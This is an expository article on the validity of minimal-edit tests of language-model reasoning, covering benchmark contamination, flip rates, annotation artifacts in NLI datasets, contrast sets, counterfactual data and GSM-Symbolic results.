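# Validity problems in minimal-edit tests of language model reasoning

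## What a minimal-edit test is and what it must get right

A minimal-edit test compares the answers that a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to questions, gives to two versions of the same question. The tester starts with a question whose answer is known, called the original item, and makes a minimal edit, which is a small change such as a new name, number, word or clause. Researchers mostly use the method on questions that take some reasoning, because they can't tell from one right answer how the model reached it. If the model worked the answer out, it should also be able to answer the edited question, but it may fail if it remembered the answer or guessed it from the wording.

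Many of these tests start from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), of the AI company OpenAI, introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had people write the problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver has to find that each person eats six. By early 2025 the best models answered about 95% of GSM8K correctly, as Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

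Part of a score like that may come from contamination, which means that test questions, or near copies of them, appear in a model's training data. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model trained on the problem about Beth's cookies can produce the answer, six, from memory. Changing the numbers is an easy way to check for this, since the memorized answer is then wrong. Writing new questions is another way, but it takes more work. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes a new set, GSM1k, which matches GSM8K on measures such as the number of steps and the share of people who solve each problem. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and the gap tended to be wider for models more likely to generate GSM8K's text. Many of the strongest models showed hardly any gap.

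### One problem, four edits

The four edits below start from an invented problem: "Ana has 12 apples and gives 5 to Ben. How many does she have left?" The answer is 7.

| Edit | Edited problem | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Mei has 12 apples and gives 5 to Omar. How many has she left? | 7 |
| New numbers | Ana has 46 apples and gives 18 to Ben. How many has she left? | 28 |
| "gives 5 to" becomes "gets 5 from" | Ana has 12 apples and gets 5 from Ben. How many has she left? | 17 |
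| Added clause | Ana has 12 apples, three of which are bruised, and gives 5 to Ben. How many has she left? | 7 |

The change from "gives" to "gets" is an answer-changing edit: the tester chose it so that the correct answer becomes different. The other three are answer-preserving edits, after which the correct answer, or the method that gives it, should stay the same. New numbers belong here because the solver still subtracts the second number from the first, although the result is no longer 7. (Usage varies. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, describe their own edits as preserving the logic of the task but not necessarily its answer.)

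*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for testing language software, makes much the same distinction. In its invariance tests, the edit should not change the output. For example, replacing one city's name with another in a tweet about an airline should not change the sentiment a model assigns to it. In its directional tests, the output should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one, so adding "You are lame" should not make the model rate the tweet as more positive. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) pairs an original item with close edits of it, most of which change the correct answer. These contrast sets are meant to expose annotation artifacts, which are patterns in how people wrote a dataset that let a model guess the answer without doing the task.

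A fair reader would fully agree with the intended answer to the version with new names, though even this kind of edit can go wrong. Suppose the tester had replaced Ana with Omar and Ben with Mei, so that the problem read "Omar has 12 apples and gives 5 to Mei. How many has she left?" "She" would now refer to Mei, and the problem doesn't give the number of apples Mei had at the start.

New numbers are safe as long as they make sense together. A program that draws them at random will eventually produce an impossible problem, such as one in which Ana has 5 apples and gives away 12. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) fills templates of GSM8K questions with new names and numbers. To avoid such problems, it attaches conditions to each template, such as requiring one number to divide another so that the answer is a whole number.

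The word "left" causes a problem in the version with "gets 5 from", because people ask what is left when something has gone. A reader who hasn't seen the original problem may well suspect a misprint, read "gets" as "gives", and answer 7.

The edit about bruised apples is the most open to dispute. It adds a distractor clause, a statement the tester considers irrelevant to the answer. Read literally, the clause is irrelevant, since a bruised apple is still an apple. But people seldom mention a number for no reason. A reader who takes the question to be about apples fit to eat could defend any answer from 4 to 7, depending on how many of the bruised ones went to Ben. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) raises the same objection to a clause about unusually small apricots, since the questioner would have little reason to mention them except to exclude them from the count.

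A distractor clause can avoid that objection. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024), another edited version of GSM8K, includes a problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. In the added clause, she feeds two of the eggs to her parrot and a neighbour gives her two to replace them. These events cancel out, so the answer is not in doubt, but the edited problem is a little harder because the solver has to follow both of them.

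### Three conditions

These cases suggest three conditions that an edited item has to meet before a change in the model's answers can count as evidence about its reasoning:

1. The edited item reads naturally.
2. It has the answer that the tester intends.
3. Only the feature under test has changed.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) gave human editors nearly the same instructions. The editors had to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive. The new label had to apply, the text had to stay coherent, and the editors had to avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers rejected only about 2% of the results.

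Edits that a language model writes need much more repair. In *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions*, Hong, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 edit questions and then screen its own edits. Human checkers found that 33% of the edits that passed the screen were correct, 36% needed minor rewording, and 31% had serious faults. In Li and colleagues' study, human annotators revised 18.85% of GPT-4's edits. The errors listed in the study include breaches of every condition above: invalid questions, distractor clauses that altered the answer, wrong answer keys, and changes beyond the one requested.

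Each kind of fault can make a good reasoner look weak, and each can also hide a weakness that is really there.

Odd wording can make a model fail a test even when its reading is sensible. If an edited problem says "gets 5 from Ben … how many has she left?", a model may treat the wording as a misprint and answer 7, as if she had given Ben 5. A sensible person might do the same, but the tester records a failure to notice who gave apples to whom. Odd wording can also help a model pass. If distractor clauses always read like stray remarks that no ordinary writer would make, a model can learn to skip them, and the tester will credit it with judging what is relevant.

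A wrong or disputable answer key is worse, because it can reward the mistake that the edit was meant to catch. Suppose the tester changes "gives" to "gets" but forgets to change the key from 7 to 17. The answer to the original question is then marked correct, and the right answer to the edited question is marked wrong. Something like this seems to have happened in SVAMP, a set of edited arithmetic problems that Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) published in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* Vendrow and colleagues found an item in it that describes 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies in all, and asks for the number of bags. The key gave 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag and presumably the answer to an earlier version of the question.

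Original items can be faulty too. One GSM8K problem gives the number of cattle stalls as ten, then as twenty in the next sentence. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contained errors serious enough to break them, while Vendrow and colleagues put the share with errors at 5%. If the original is broken, the test compares two questions, at least one of which has no right answer.

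An edit can bring unintended changes. If the new numbers are 4,812 and 1,975, a model may correctly choose to subtract but get the subtraction wrong, and the tester may mistake the arithmetic error for a reasoning error. An extra change can also give the answer away. Suppose a tester finds "left" awkward after "gets 5 from" and replaces it with "altogether". "Altogether" strongly hints at addition, so a model that relies on such hints will reach 17 without using the direction of the gift. The first and third conditions therefore conflict, because repairing the wording requires a second edit. The tester can avoid this by planning for the edit when choosing the original. Patel and colleagues have a problem much like the apple one, in which Jack gives pens to Mary and the question is how many pens Jack has "now". That word fits whether Jack gives or receives, so the tester can reverse the gift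 and change nothing else.

A broken condition damages construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct, in the social sciences, is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, as one can measure a person's height. Reasoning is a construct, unlike the number of apple problems a model gets right. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for *Measuring what Matters* and found that only about half came with any evidence of construct validity. Using GSM8K as a worked example, they judged it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions but doubted the inference from that performance to "logical reasoning". Edited versions of GSM8K rely on the same inference, and their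 edits may also be faulty.

### Accuracy drop and flip rate

Most reports of minimal-edit tests lead with the accuracy drop: the percentage of original items that the model gets right, minus the percentage of edited items that it gets right. GPT-4, for example, got 93.25% on GSM8K and 85.58% on the edited questions of Li and colleagues, a drop of 7.67 percentage points. (They themselves divide the drop by the original score, which gives 8.23%. The two conventions come apart badly for weak models, so it matters which one a figure follows.)

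The flip rate is the share of items on which a model's answer differs between the original and the edited version. It counts changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, whereas an accuracy drop measures only the difference between the two. Two imaginary models, each tested on 100 items with an answer-preserving edit such as new names, show how much the two measures can differ.

| | Model A | Model B |
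|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 70 | 55 |
| Right on the original, wrong on the edit | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong on the original, right on the edit | 0 | 15 |
| Same wrong answer on both | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy, original then edited | 80%, 70% | 80%, 70% |
| Accuracy drop | 10 points | 10 points |
| Flip rate | 10% | 40% |

Model A lost ten items and gained none, as one would expect if the edit made some problems harder for it. Model B looks unsteady, because it gained 15 items from a change of names, which cannot have improved its arithmetic.

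Real models show this two-way movement. Li and colleagues also report that GPT-4 solved both the original and its edit in 81.54% of pairs. It therefore solved only the original in 11.71% of pairs and only the edit in 4.04%, which accounts for the net drop of 7.67 points. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of made-up words in front of test questions. This is a far bigger change than a minimal edit, but gains and losses can offset each other in the same way. On one set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change. Its accuracy on individual questions, measured over repeated attempts, shifted by 4.3 points on average after a correction for chance, and it fell by 19.7 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions.

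A low flip rate does not by itself show that a model reasons well. Model A gave the same wrong answer twice on 20 items, and none of those count as flips. A model that always answered 3 would never flip. High accuracy also limits the flip rate, because when the correct answer stays the same, every flip involves at least one wrong answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of reordered multiple-choice options, shows that with K versions of each item and an average accuracy of A, the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − A). For the two models in the table, with two versions and an average accuracy of 75%, the limit is 50%.

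The ideal flip rate depends on the edit. It is zero for new names and 100% for "gets 5 from", where every answer should change. With new numbers, the two correct answers differ by design, so the tester has to compare whether the model got each one right. Almost any rewording changes a few answers, so a flip rate should be compared with a paraphrase baseline, the share of answers that change after harmless rewording. If 8% of a model's answers change when "How many has she left?" becomes "How many apples remain?", a flip rate of 10% after the bruised-apples clause is added is weak evidence that the model has trouble with distractors.

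### Three views of a drop

Researchers disagree about what sensitivity to small edits shows. Mirzadeh and colleagues take a drop in accuracy as a sign that the model matches patterns from its training data instead of reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) and the audit in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argue that much of such a drop can come from the test itself, through chance, larger numbers or ambiguous clauses. Kelly and colleagues use edits to measure reliability, meaning how consistently a model succeeds at simple tasks it can do.

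## Why edits were brought in, and the cues that edits add

Much of the case for minimal edits rests on a 2018 finding that simple programs could score well on popular language datasets when given only half of each question. The datasets were for natural language inference, a task in which each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The solver takes the premise as true and decides whether the hypothesis must then be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). For example, "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" entails "There are two women outdoors" and contradicts "There are two women in the living room."

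These sentences come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs. Its makers took photo captions as premises and paid crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to write one hypothesis per label for each caption. A label such as "contradiction" describes how two sentences relate, so nobody should be able to work it out from the hypothesis alone.

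### Guessing the label from one sentence

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly. The majority baseline, which always chooses the most common label, gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset that also draws on fiction, letters and telephone speech, fastText reached 53.9% on the kinds of text in its training data and 52.3% on other kinds, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

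In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, published the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence in both directions, on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request.

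Certain words explain much of this success. Both teams looked for the words most closely tied to each label in SNLI and suggested why writers had chosen them.

| Label | Telltale words | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, animal, instrument, least | The writer replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal") or an exact number with "at least" |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | The writer added a plausible detail that the premise doesn't settle |
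| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | The writer denied the premise, put its people to sleep, or swapped the dog in the photo for a cat |

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word signals a label by the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label. In their count, all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". Most captions describe an activity that a sleeping person can't be doing. The instructions probably also led writers to use certain words. Gururangan and colleagues point out that SNLI's sample premise had two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypothesis for entailment was "There are animals outdoors."

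Models that read both sentences seem to have used the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test items by whether fastText had labeled them correctly. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the items fastText got right and 72.7% on the others. That gap doesn't measure the effect of the cues exactly, since items without a telltale word may also be harder in other ways.

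A model can answer correctly from half the question even when the dataset isn't faulty. In one of the ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues' classifier correctly accepted that some experts were "sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign, which requires only general knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, deals with a similar case. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question was about recycling. The toolkit has GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. It reports a shortcut only if they choose correctly and their guess doesn't match the real question.

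Deleting the easily guessed items is a poor remedy. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. Giving the easily guessed items less weight in training helps only a little. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that this lowered a measure of a model's agreement with the biased cues from 49.85% to 45.00%. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the cues across labels, so that "no" would appear as often in true hypotheses as in false ones.

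### Contrast sets

A minimal edit can balance a cue because it changes the label but keeps most of the wording. For example, the premise "A man is running" contradicts the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". If the tester changes the premise to "A man is snoring in a chair", the hypothesis becomes true, although it still contains "sleeping". A model that relies on that word will get one of the two items wrong.

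Gardner and colleagues applied this idea to ten datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its makers, wrote the edits by hand. Gardner and colleagues preferred these researchers to crowd workers because the researchers best understood what the dataset should test. They also advised against checking a model's answers while editing, since the edits would then target that model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes, and at that rate a thousand would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

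Their formal definition starts from a decision boundary, by which they mean a division of all possible items among the correct labels. The local decision boundary around an original item x is the part of that division close to x:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here x′ is a possible item, y′ is its correct label, d is the distance between two items, and ε is a small limit. A contrast set is any sample from this collection. Gardner and colleagues gave no formula for d and let the editors judge what counts as close.

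They scored models by contrast consistency, the percentage of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. The table gives results for six of the ten datasets. The models were at or near the best of their time. Some of the scores measure partial overlap with the correct answer instead of plain accuracy.

| Dataset | Model: original, edited | Consistency | People: original, edited |
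|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8, 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3, 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3, 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5, 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a word refers to) | 70.5, 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2, 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7, 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0, 73.0 |
| DROP (arithmetic and ordering in a passage) | 79.9, 54.2 | 39.0 | not tested |
| UD English (which word a phrase belongs to) | 64.7, 46.0 | 17.3 | not tested |

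Consistency is lower than accuracy partly because a model has more chances to fail. If a model's errors on original and edited film reviews were unrelated, it would get both right in about 79% of pairs (0.938 × 0.842), which is close to the actual 77.8%. For UD English, unrelated errors would give about 30%, but the actual figure was 17.3%, so the UD English model must often have got exactly one sentence of a pair right. That would happen if it ignored the content of the phrase. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", and in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". A model that always chooses "talks" gets one of them right. Gardner and colleagues gave the same explanation.

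The edited items might have been harder than the originals. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original items and as many edited ones from each of four datasets, and nobody answered items they had edited. Their scores fell by 3 points or less on three datasets. On Quoref they fell by 6.8 points, nearly half of the model's 15.1-point drop, so some of that drop may come from harder or less clear questions. The check was also limited because the researchers were specialists and didn't try DROP, where the model's score fell the most.

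DROP needed such a check because its editors added reasoning steps to some questions, which made them harder as well as different. The extra steps can't account for the whole fall in score, because the model scored 67.5 on questions with added steps and only 47.3 on questions where the editors had changed the order of events.

Gardner and colleagues also note that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A wrong answer shows that a model fails somewhere near the original item, but right answers to three edits don't show that it would answer a fourth correctly.

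### Why a single predictive word counts as an artifact

Experts who write contrast sets have to guess where the cues are. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposed a general rule instead: in a test of language understanding, any single word that predicts the label is an artifact.

Their argument begins with how language works. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in unfavourable ones, but a competent reader doesn't call a review favourable because it contains "amazing". The reviewer may have written "It's amazing that anyone paid for this." Meaning depends on how words combine, so a fair test should force a model to combine them. In a task with two labels, this requires that

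p(y | xᵢ) = 1/2

for every word i, where xᵢ means that the word is present and y is one of the labels. With SNLI's three labels, the share should be one third. They call a task that meets the condition a competency problem.

This standard is strict, because the link between "amazing" and praise is real and would help anyone who only wants to sort reviews. *Competency Problems* acknowledges this and treats the link as a fault only when the aim is to test understanding.

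The argument then turns to how writers bring in bias. Imagine that a writer draws items from an unbiased supply and, whenever "amazing" turns up in an unfavourable review, throws the review away with probability r. The writer keeps all the favourable reviews containing the word but only a share 1 − r of the unfavourable ones. Among the reviews that remain, the favourable share is

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

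This is 1/2 if r is 0, 2/3 if r is 1/2, and 1 if r is 1. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not change the bias but makes it easier to detect.

The statistical test for such a bias compares the observed share p̂ of items with a given label, among the n items containing the word, with the share p₀ that an unbiased dataset would have:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

For "sleeping", Poliak and colleagues' figures give n = 108 and p̂ = 0.88. With p₀ = 1/3, z is about 12. SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so some would look biased by chance. The researchers corrected for the number of words, which gives a threshold of about z = 5.

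Because z grows with n, a common word can fail the test with only a slight bias. A word that occurs 10,000 times needs a share of only 36% to exceed the threshold. Ordinary words such as "for" and "to" were among the clearest signs of a neutral hypothesis. A model trained on SNLI had learned these biases too. When the researchers gave it a single word and no other text, its predicted probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z for that label than for those with the lowest. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the word in a sentence.

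### When an edit removes a cue

Edits can remove a correlation of this kind, leave it in place or reverse it, depending on how often they change the label. Suppose that 80% of the original reviews with "amazing" are favourable and that the editors never touch the word. If a share s of the edits change the label, the favourable share among the edited reviews is

0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s

The share stays at 80% if no edit changes the label and falls to 20% if every edit does, in which case "amazing" predicts an unfavourable review. The share is 50% only when s is one half.

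*Competency Problems* proves a more general result, which allows for edits that add or remove the word. If several quantities are independent, the edited items are unbiased only in three cases: the originals were already unbiased, the edits change the label half the time for each word, or the edits reverse the presence of every word. The third case is impossible with real sentences. The researchers concede that human editors won't satisfy the independence assumptions either, and offer the result as guidance. Editors should change the label about half the time, whichever words they alter, and should keep testing the edited data for new cues.

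Two of the contrast sets fit the theory. In the edited questions from BoolQ, a yes-or-no dataset, the median word had an s of 0.43, and almost no word predicted the answer. Every edit to an IMDb review changed the label, and the edited reviews had much the same predictive words as the originals. But the BoolQ contrast set has only 339 edited questions, so a test on it can miss a modest bias.

The condition applies to edited items used without their originals. If the tester keeps each original with its edit, 80% of the originals containing "amazing" are favourable, compared with 20% of the edits containing it, or 50% overall. A test made of complete pairs can therefore be balanced even when every edit changes the label, as long as the edits leave the telltale word in place. The test loses this balance when editors change the label by adding or removing that word.

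A model can likewise learn to skip distractor clauses in arithmetic problems. This strategy would fail if some of the added clauses changed the answer.

### Training on edited examples

Kaushik and colleagues hoped that edits could improve models through training as well as test them. Their counterfactually augmented data combine original items with edits that change the label. For SNLI, crowd workers edited the premise alone and the hypothesis alone to fit each of the two other labels, making four edits per original. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

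The edits weakened the old cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on 8,300 unedited pairs got 60.2% of ordinary SNLI items right, while one trained on a mix of 8,300 original and edited pairs got 44.0%, against a majority baseline of 34.7%. Edited film reviews also helped with unfamiliar text. The language model BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on 3,400 original and edited film reviews, and 80.0% after training on 3,400 unedited ones.

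Later studies found much less benefit. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, on the same edited SNLI data. It did no better on MultiNLI than after training on an equal number of unedited pairs. The edited data were more repetitive, with about 42,500 different four-word sequences against 60,200 in the unedited data, which may partly explain this. RoBERTa also did worse after training on the edited data than after training on the 1,700 originals alone when "and false is not true" was added to the end of the hypotheses, which doesn't affect the label.

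Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the problem to the editors' habits. Among hypotheses with a negation word, the share of contradictions was even higher in the edited data than in the originals. "No" is on Kaushik and colleagues' list of the words workers most often inserted to turn a true hypothesis into a false one, which may explain the increase. Edits to hypotheses therefore probably strengthened the link between "no" and contradiction, which edits to premises had weakened. On MultiNLI items that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, models trained on the edited data got 55.7% right, against 63.3% for models trained on unedited data.

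Joshi and He found another problem with training on edits. Models learn mainly from the features that editors happen to change. If every edit turns "eating" into "drinking", a model learns to rely on the verbs and may miss a change from two children to three. In their experiments, a model trained on edits that insert words got 79.3% on new edits of that type but only 55.0% on edits involving negation. A model trained on unedited data got 69.3% on the same negation edits. Using more types of edit, with the total number of examples fixed, improved accuracy on MultiNLI.

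*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) addressed the lack of variety by letting a language model rewrite reviews more freely. In some settings, classifiers improved more from training on these rewrites than from training on people's minimal edits. But free rewriting is less useful in a test because it changes several features at once.

All these results concern training, and Huang and colleagues still recommended edits for test sets. A cue in a test does little harm unless models have met the same pattern before, which is one reason Gardner and colleagues didn't release contrast sets for training. That protection weakens if edited items end up in the training data of later models. BERT learned to tell Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews from the originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On edited SNLI pairs, it did little or no better than the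 majority baseline.

### Cues in text that language models write

Researchers have since used language models to write test items, and these items share some patterns with those written by crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral almost the same instructions that SNLI's writers had received. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT then correctly labeled 96% of GPT-4's items, 91% of Llama 2's and 86% of Mistral's, compared with 72% of the items written by people.

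The models repeated themselves far more than people did. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training items, which include only about 45,000 contradictions. Using only ten words, a simple classifier labelled over 60% of each model's items correctly, but it barely beat the majority baseline on human-written items. An earlier report on the experiment, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), found that many of the telltale words, such as "couch" and "someone", were in the instructions.

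Too many of the items followed the same pattern. Checking the answers one by one would not have exposed this, because most of them were correct. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI.

All three models are now old, and the study used their output without filtering. *SEA-NLI* (2026), on inference about Southeast Asian culture, reviews several projects that filtered model-written items or had people oversee them, and concludes that such data can reduce bias. Without filtering or oversight, other kinds of question also have faults. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) found that about two thirds of the multiple-choice questions a model wrote for data science courses did not meet their objectives. Some hinted at the answer, and others had wrong options that a student could rule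 out without knowing the subject.

A model has less room for stock phrases when it edits a sentence than when it writes a new one, and the tester can choose which sentence the model may edit. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) looked for two-word cues in SNLI, such as "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times and always in a contradiction. GPT-5 mini then edited the premises of items containing such cues so that the label changed, while the hypotheses stayed fixed. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the edits, and any disagreement led to rejection. In the finished test pairs, the leading cues appeared with a given label exactly half the time. After further training on a mix of edited and ordinary pairs, a small model got both items right in 81.0% of the test pairs, up from 63.5%.

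The figure of one half follows from the design, because each hypothesis now appears once with each of two labels. Any new cues would be in the premises. In one of Román Jaimes's examples, GPT-5 mini made a premise contradict its hypothesis by adding that a girl posing for a picture was "alone". Kaushik and colleagues list "alone" among the words their human editors most often inserted into premises for the same purpose. The same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so part of the gain in consistency could come from learning how GPT-5 mini edits.

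Models also differ in how much text they change. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models edited a text to change their own answer. On one dataset, three models succeeded between 89% and 100% of the time, but their edit sizes ranged from 14 to 61 on the same scale. A larger edit leaves more room for habitual wording. Testers can look for such wording as Gururangan and colleagues did, by training a simple classifier on the edited sentences alone and comparing its accuracy with the majority baseline.

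## The view that a drop after a small edit shows pattern matching

A child who can work out how many apples Ana has left can still do it when the girl's name is Mei or the numbers are different. If a language model solves Ana's problem but fails Mei's, it probably didn't work out Ana's answer either. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models by changing the names and numbers in problems, and concluded that the models were probably matching patterns.

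They define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a "novel" goal. Requiring novelty excludes both remembering a solution and copying steps from solutions seen earlier. Pattern matching in their sense can still be quite abstract. For example, a model might learn that stories about giving things away usually end in subtraction, and apply this to people and objects it has never encountered. But it would subtract because the story resembles others, without understanding why subtraction gives the answer.

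Their argument has roughly this form:

1. A solver who understands a word problem gets the answer from the relations between its quantities.
2. New names, new numbers and irrelevant remarks leave those relations as they were.
3. So a solver who understands the original item will also solve the edited one, apart from rare slips.
4. Language models often solve the original item and fail the edited one.
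5. So the models did not get those answers from the relations between the quantities.
6. The best remaining explanation is that they matched the question to similar ones in their training data.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues state what they expect of a "true reasoner" when only the names change:

P(edited version right | original right) = 1

P(edited version right | original wrong) = 0

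The second line means that a solver who fails the original problem should also fail the version with new names. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people occasionally make mistakes, but they think this is very rare in grade-school arithmetic, especially when people can work on paper. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, did not behave like this ideal solver, and they report that other models behaved similarly.

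The last step of the argument is the hardest to secure, because the tester first has to rule out faulty questions and arithmetic slips.

### How GSM-Symbolic works

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template with a range of permitted values for every name and number. They generated 50 versions of each question and arranged the 5,000 versions into 50 sets, each containing one version of every original. A model therefore gets 50 scores, one for each set, and their spread shows how much its accuracy depends on the particular names and numbers.

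The researchers used a program to check that no original value remained in each template, that the original values met its conditions, and that putting them back gave the original answer. People also read ten random versions of each template. After testing the models, the researchers reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This review would catch most wrong answer keys, since hardly any model would match them, but it would miss an ambiguous question if at least two of the 25 models gave the intended answer.

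The researchers kept the numbers close to GSM8K's but had to widen the ranges a little to get enough valid versions. To see whether arithmetic errors could explain the drops, they checked the equations in the answers of one model, Gemma2-9b-it. It got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic.

Of the 25 models, 21 were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four came from OpenAI. Each prompt began with eight solved GSM8K problems and included an instruction to think step by step. Every model except OpenAI's o1 models always chose the most likely next word, so the same prompt gave the same answer each time, and any variation in these models' scores came from the questions.

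Separate versions of the test changed only the names or only the numbers. Others removed a clause or added one or two, which makes the problem easier or harder. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call:

| Version | Clause added to the question above it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One clause fewer | (The call costs $0.60 a minute) | $36 |
| Standard | After 10 minutes the price drops to $0.50 a minute | $31 |
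| One clause more | After 25 minutes it drops to $0.30 a minute | $24 |
| Two clauses more | Bills over $10 get a 25% discount | $18 |

The last variant, GSM-NoOp, adds a distractor clause to each question. "NoOp" is short for "no operation", because the solver should do nothing with the clause.

### What the models scored in 2024

These scores are too old to show how the models of 2026 would do, but they matter because most of the later dispute is about them. The table gives percentages for eight of the 25 models, from weaker to stronger.

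| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | One clause more | Two clauses more | Distractor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 24.5 | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
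| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered Phi-2's accuracy by almost 12 points but made no real difference to GPT-4o's, and o1-mini did slightly better on the edited questions. Accuracy also varied between sets of edited questions, with a gap between the best and worst sets of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues would not expect such variation from a student who understands the mathematics, though later re-analyses attributed much of it to chance.

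When only the names changed, the average score stayed close to the score on the original questions. It fell more when the numbers changed, and most when both changed. Memorized answers would produce this order because they fail only when the numbers change, so Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the drop.

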